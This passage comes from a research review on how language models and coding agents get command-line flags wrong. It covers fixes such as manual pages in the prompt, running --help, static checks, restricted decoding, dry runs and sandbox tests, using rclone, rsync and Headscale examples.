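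This is weak evidence about niche tools, because the tasks rely on everyday utilities whose flags appear all over the training data. The scoring may also have missed wrong flags. It accepted outputs above a similarity threshold of 0.75, and the researchers had tested it on pairs of equivalent commands and pairs of unrelated ones. A correct command is much easier to distinguish from an unrelated one than from the same command with one wrong flag.

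Jacobs, Lapon and Naessens tested the same scoring method more strictly in *Local LLMs for NL2Bash*, presented at a security workshop in February 2026. When they added realistic mistakes, such as deleting every file in a folder instead of only the text files, the best threshold rose to 0.92. GPT-4o's 74% may therefore include some commands that were only nearly correct.

Jacobs and colleagues then ran 22 open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on the same tasks, except twelve they couldn't score reliably. A model had three turns to complete a task, could see the output of its earlier commands, and had to succeed in at least two of three attempts. In one setup, software searched 981 manual pages and put two of them in the prompt.

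| Added to the prompt | Average share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% |
| Two manual pages found by search | 56% |
| Pages for the programs in the correct answer | 62% |
| Five solved examples found by search | 37% |

The search found a relevant manual page only 23% of the time. Relevant pages raised performance by 3.6% and irrelevant ones lowered it by 6.4%. If those are percentage points, the expected change is 0.23 × 3.6 − 0.77 × 6.4 ≈ −4.1, almost exactly the drop in the table.

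Even the right pages added only two points on average, although they were chosen using the correct answer and so hinted at which program to use. The effect varied a lot by model, with Qwen2.5-7B rising from 64% to 74% and a compressed version of Qwen2.5-32B falling from 63% to 50%. The software cut pages at about 4,000 tokens, so a flag described near the end of a long manual never reached the model. It also cut short more than half of the solved examples. Irrelevant examples led models to use the wrong program, such as `ln` instead of `cp`.

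The manual helped less here than in the tests by Zhou and colleagues, probably because these models already knew most of the flags. Similarly, in the CloudAPIBench results, documentation helped most with rare functions, and an unreliable search did most harm on common ones. For a niche tool, the ten-point gain is probably the better estimate, provided the model gets the right page.

The manual page can be short. In *NovelAPIBench* (2026), which tests models on unfamiliar functions, examples combined with explicit interface details worked nearly as well as fuller documentation.

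### Agents that can run `--help`

A coding agent can run the program with `--help` instead of using a search engine to find the right manual page. The output also describes the installed version.

*Connecting AI Agents to Live Discrete Element Simulations* (2026) describes one such lookup in PFC, a program that simulates materials as collections of particles. The agent wanted to set the velocity of one ball and had a tool for browsing PFC's documentation level by level. It started from the list of categories, then guessed a command that doesn't exist. The error listed the twenty commands under `ball`, whereas Headscale's error message gave Claude Code no such list. The agent's third call opened the right page, `ball attribute`. The whole lookup took 4,291 tokens.

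That agent had a purpose-built documentation tool. Nobody seems to have measured how often agents run `--help` on an unfamiliar program without being told to. This may be because most evaluations emphasise the final outcome and cover the steps leading to it unevenly, as Bin, Yuan and colleagues (2026) note in the survey *Terminal Agents*.

The closest evidence comes from *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026), which tests whether agents investigate useful things they come across. In one run, the open model gpt-oss-120b listed the available command-line apps, including one called `solution`, and moved on without finding out what it did. In a related test, the researchers put the full solution to each terminal task in the prompt, and the agent solved 76.25% of the tasks. Since the agent could use solutions it was given, the paper concludes that agents lack a spontaneous trigger to investigate.

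This is only indirect evidence about manuals. An agent might reasonably avoid something called `solution` because using it looks like cheating, whereas reading `--help` is routine. But Claude Code behaved similarly with Headscale, trying several old commands before it looked anything up. Users can avoid the uncertainty by telling the agent to run `rclone sync --help` first.

### Checks against a list of valid names

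Static analysis software can also check the model's output against the real interface without running the code. In *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026) tested three such tools on Python code from six models. The tools caught between 14% and 85% of invented library features, depending on the model and benchmark. After examining 600 cases by hand, the researchers estimated that even an ideal static tool would catch at most 48.5% to 77%.

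One of the tools missed an invented argument, `punctuation_pattern`, because it checked only calls that began with the library's name, and this call didn't. Flags should be easier to check than Python arguments because they are usually written out after the program's name.

The other approach is restricted decoding, which prevents the model from writing an invalid name. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied it to Python packages, using a list of all 706,618 names on PyPI. When the model begins a package name after `pip install`, the software blocks every token that can't lead to a name on the list. The rate of invented packages fell to zero in all five models tested, including DeepSeek-Coder, where it had been 8.39%. Generation took 7% to 28% longer.

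The method guarantees that the package exists, but it may still be the wrong one. Liu and colleagues give the example of `google-protobuf`, a name that models derive from the import path `google.protobuf`. The real package is `protobuf`. Many real packages begin with `google-`, so the software would allow that prefix, and the model could then finish only with the name of another package that starts with it. The study checks only whether packages exist, so it doesn't show how often the method leads to a real but unsuitable package.

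*DocCGen* (2024) extends restricted decoding to Bash. It uses lists of each utility's valid flags and subcommands, collected from Linux manual pages, and lets the model write only flags that are on those lists.

Forcing a model to use valid names doesn't give it the missing knowledge. Miranda-Pena and colleagues asked a model for a horizontal stem plot, and it used the argument `use_line_collection`, which older releases of the plotting library had. When they restricted its decoding to valid arguments, none of the ones it wrote made the plot horizontal. Across three small models and three benchmarks, the restriction reduced invented features in six of nine comparisons and lowered the share of correct programs in six of nine.

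Restricting the output can also make a model perform much worse. Westenfelder and colleagues limited the first word of each command to a list of Bash utilities. This raised the score of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 17% to 39%, but lowered that of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 61% to 8%.

### A valid flag with the wrong meaning

Suppose a user wants a nightly upload of `photos` to `remote:backup`, with a line of output for each change and no deletions. A model that carries over rsync's habits might write:

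`rclone sync photos remote:backup -i --keep-extras`

A static check would report `--keep-extras`, which rclone doesn't have, and restricted decoding would have prevented the model from writing it. Both methods would accept `-i`, which makes rclone ask for confirmation, and `sync`, which deletes extra files. Catching these two errors requires running the command safely.

| Error | List of valid flags | Dry run | Test on disposable files |
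|---|---|---|---|
| `--keep-extras` doesn't exist | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| `-i` asks for confirmation | Missed | Probably missed | Caught |
| `sync` deletes extra files | Missed | Caught, if run on the real folders | Caught, if the test backup contains extra files |

A dry run would probably not reveal the problem with `-i`, because it changes nothing and so rclone wouldn't prompt for confirmation. A test on disposable files would reveal it, because the command would stop and wait for an answer, and nobody would be there to respond when it runs at night.

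The choice of test files also matters. Agarwal and colleagues point out that in a folder containing only text files, a command that deletes everything leaves the same result as one that deletes only text files.

A model can get even the dry-run flag wrong. `git push -n` is a dry run, but `git commit -n` makes a real commit and skips the checks that normally run first.

Westenfelder and colleagues recommend running commands that have no dry run in a sandbox, which keeps their effects away from the user's real files. In their tests, a Llama model asked to remove empty folders also wrote `rm -f /dev/null`, which deletes a special file that Linux programs use to discard output. The command corrupted the test system, although `-f` is a valid flag of `rm`.

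rsync itself can help with such tests. Jacobs and colleagues tracked what each command had changed by running rsync with `--dry-run` and `--itemize-changes`, which also shows changes to permissions and ownership. A user could compare a test folder with an untouched copy in the same way.

### Errors that remain with the manual in the prompt

The manual may be for the wrong version. A page or flag list from before Headscale 0.26 would list `headscale routes enable` but not `headscale nodes approve-routes`. With restricted decoding, a model given an outdated list could not write the correct command. Liu and colleagues suggest refreshing their package list regularly for this reason. Nobody seems to have measured how often models receive a manual for the wrong version, but the old Headscale guide on Mintlify shows that such pages are easy to find. Running `--help` avoids the problem unless the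 command will run on another machine. Macs and Linux servers, for instance, come with different versions of `sed`.

Manual pages can also be incomplete. In *The Command Line GUIde*, Kasibatla, Medleri Hiremath and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn the manual pages of 20 common programs into formal grammars, then tested the grammars on commands collected from the web. The grammar for `head` accepted 52.9% of the commands and the one for `tail` 64.6%, mainly because both programs accept a bare number, as in `head -8`, which their manual pages don't mention. Adding that form by hand raised the figures to 97.1% and 96.9%. A checker built from the unrepaired grammars would have rejected many correct commands.

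The grammar for rsync accepted 80.8%. Kasibatla and colleagues say the model struggled with the length of rsync's manual page, so a thorough manual can also cause problems.

Finally, a model may have the right documentation and still write from habit. In the study of Python updates described earlier, Ashik and colleagues found that with full documentation, 92.87% of answers adopted the change at least in part, but about a third of those didn't run. Even after the researchers added step-by-step reasoning and a self-check, 781 answers adopted the change and failed to run. Of these, 26.6% had wrong parameters and another 16% assumed behaviour that contradicted the function's specification. Some of these errors may be misreadings, and the study doesn't separate those from errors of habit.

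When an existing function had changed, adding the documentation lowered the share of answers that ran for two of the eleven models. GPT-4o mini's share fell from 77.69% to 70.16%, and CodeLlama-13B's from 41.90% to 14.29%. The reasoning and self-check, which told the model to look for removed functions and unsupported arguments, raised CodeLlama-13B's share to 64.17%. Across all models and types of change, they raised the share to about 74%. A similar instruction for shell commands would tell the model to compare every flag with the manual before answering, though the study didn't test this.

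Training may help too. In *NovelAPIBench*, fine-tuning improved models' use of functions they hadn't trained on, but mainly when the prompt included information about those functions. Developers could therefore train a model to follow manuals in general, without teaching it every niche tool.
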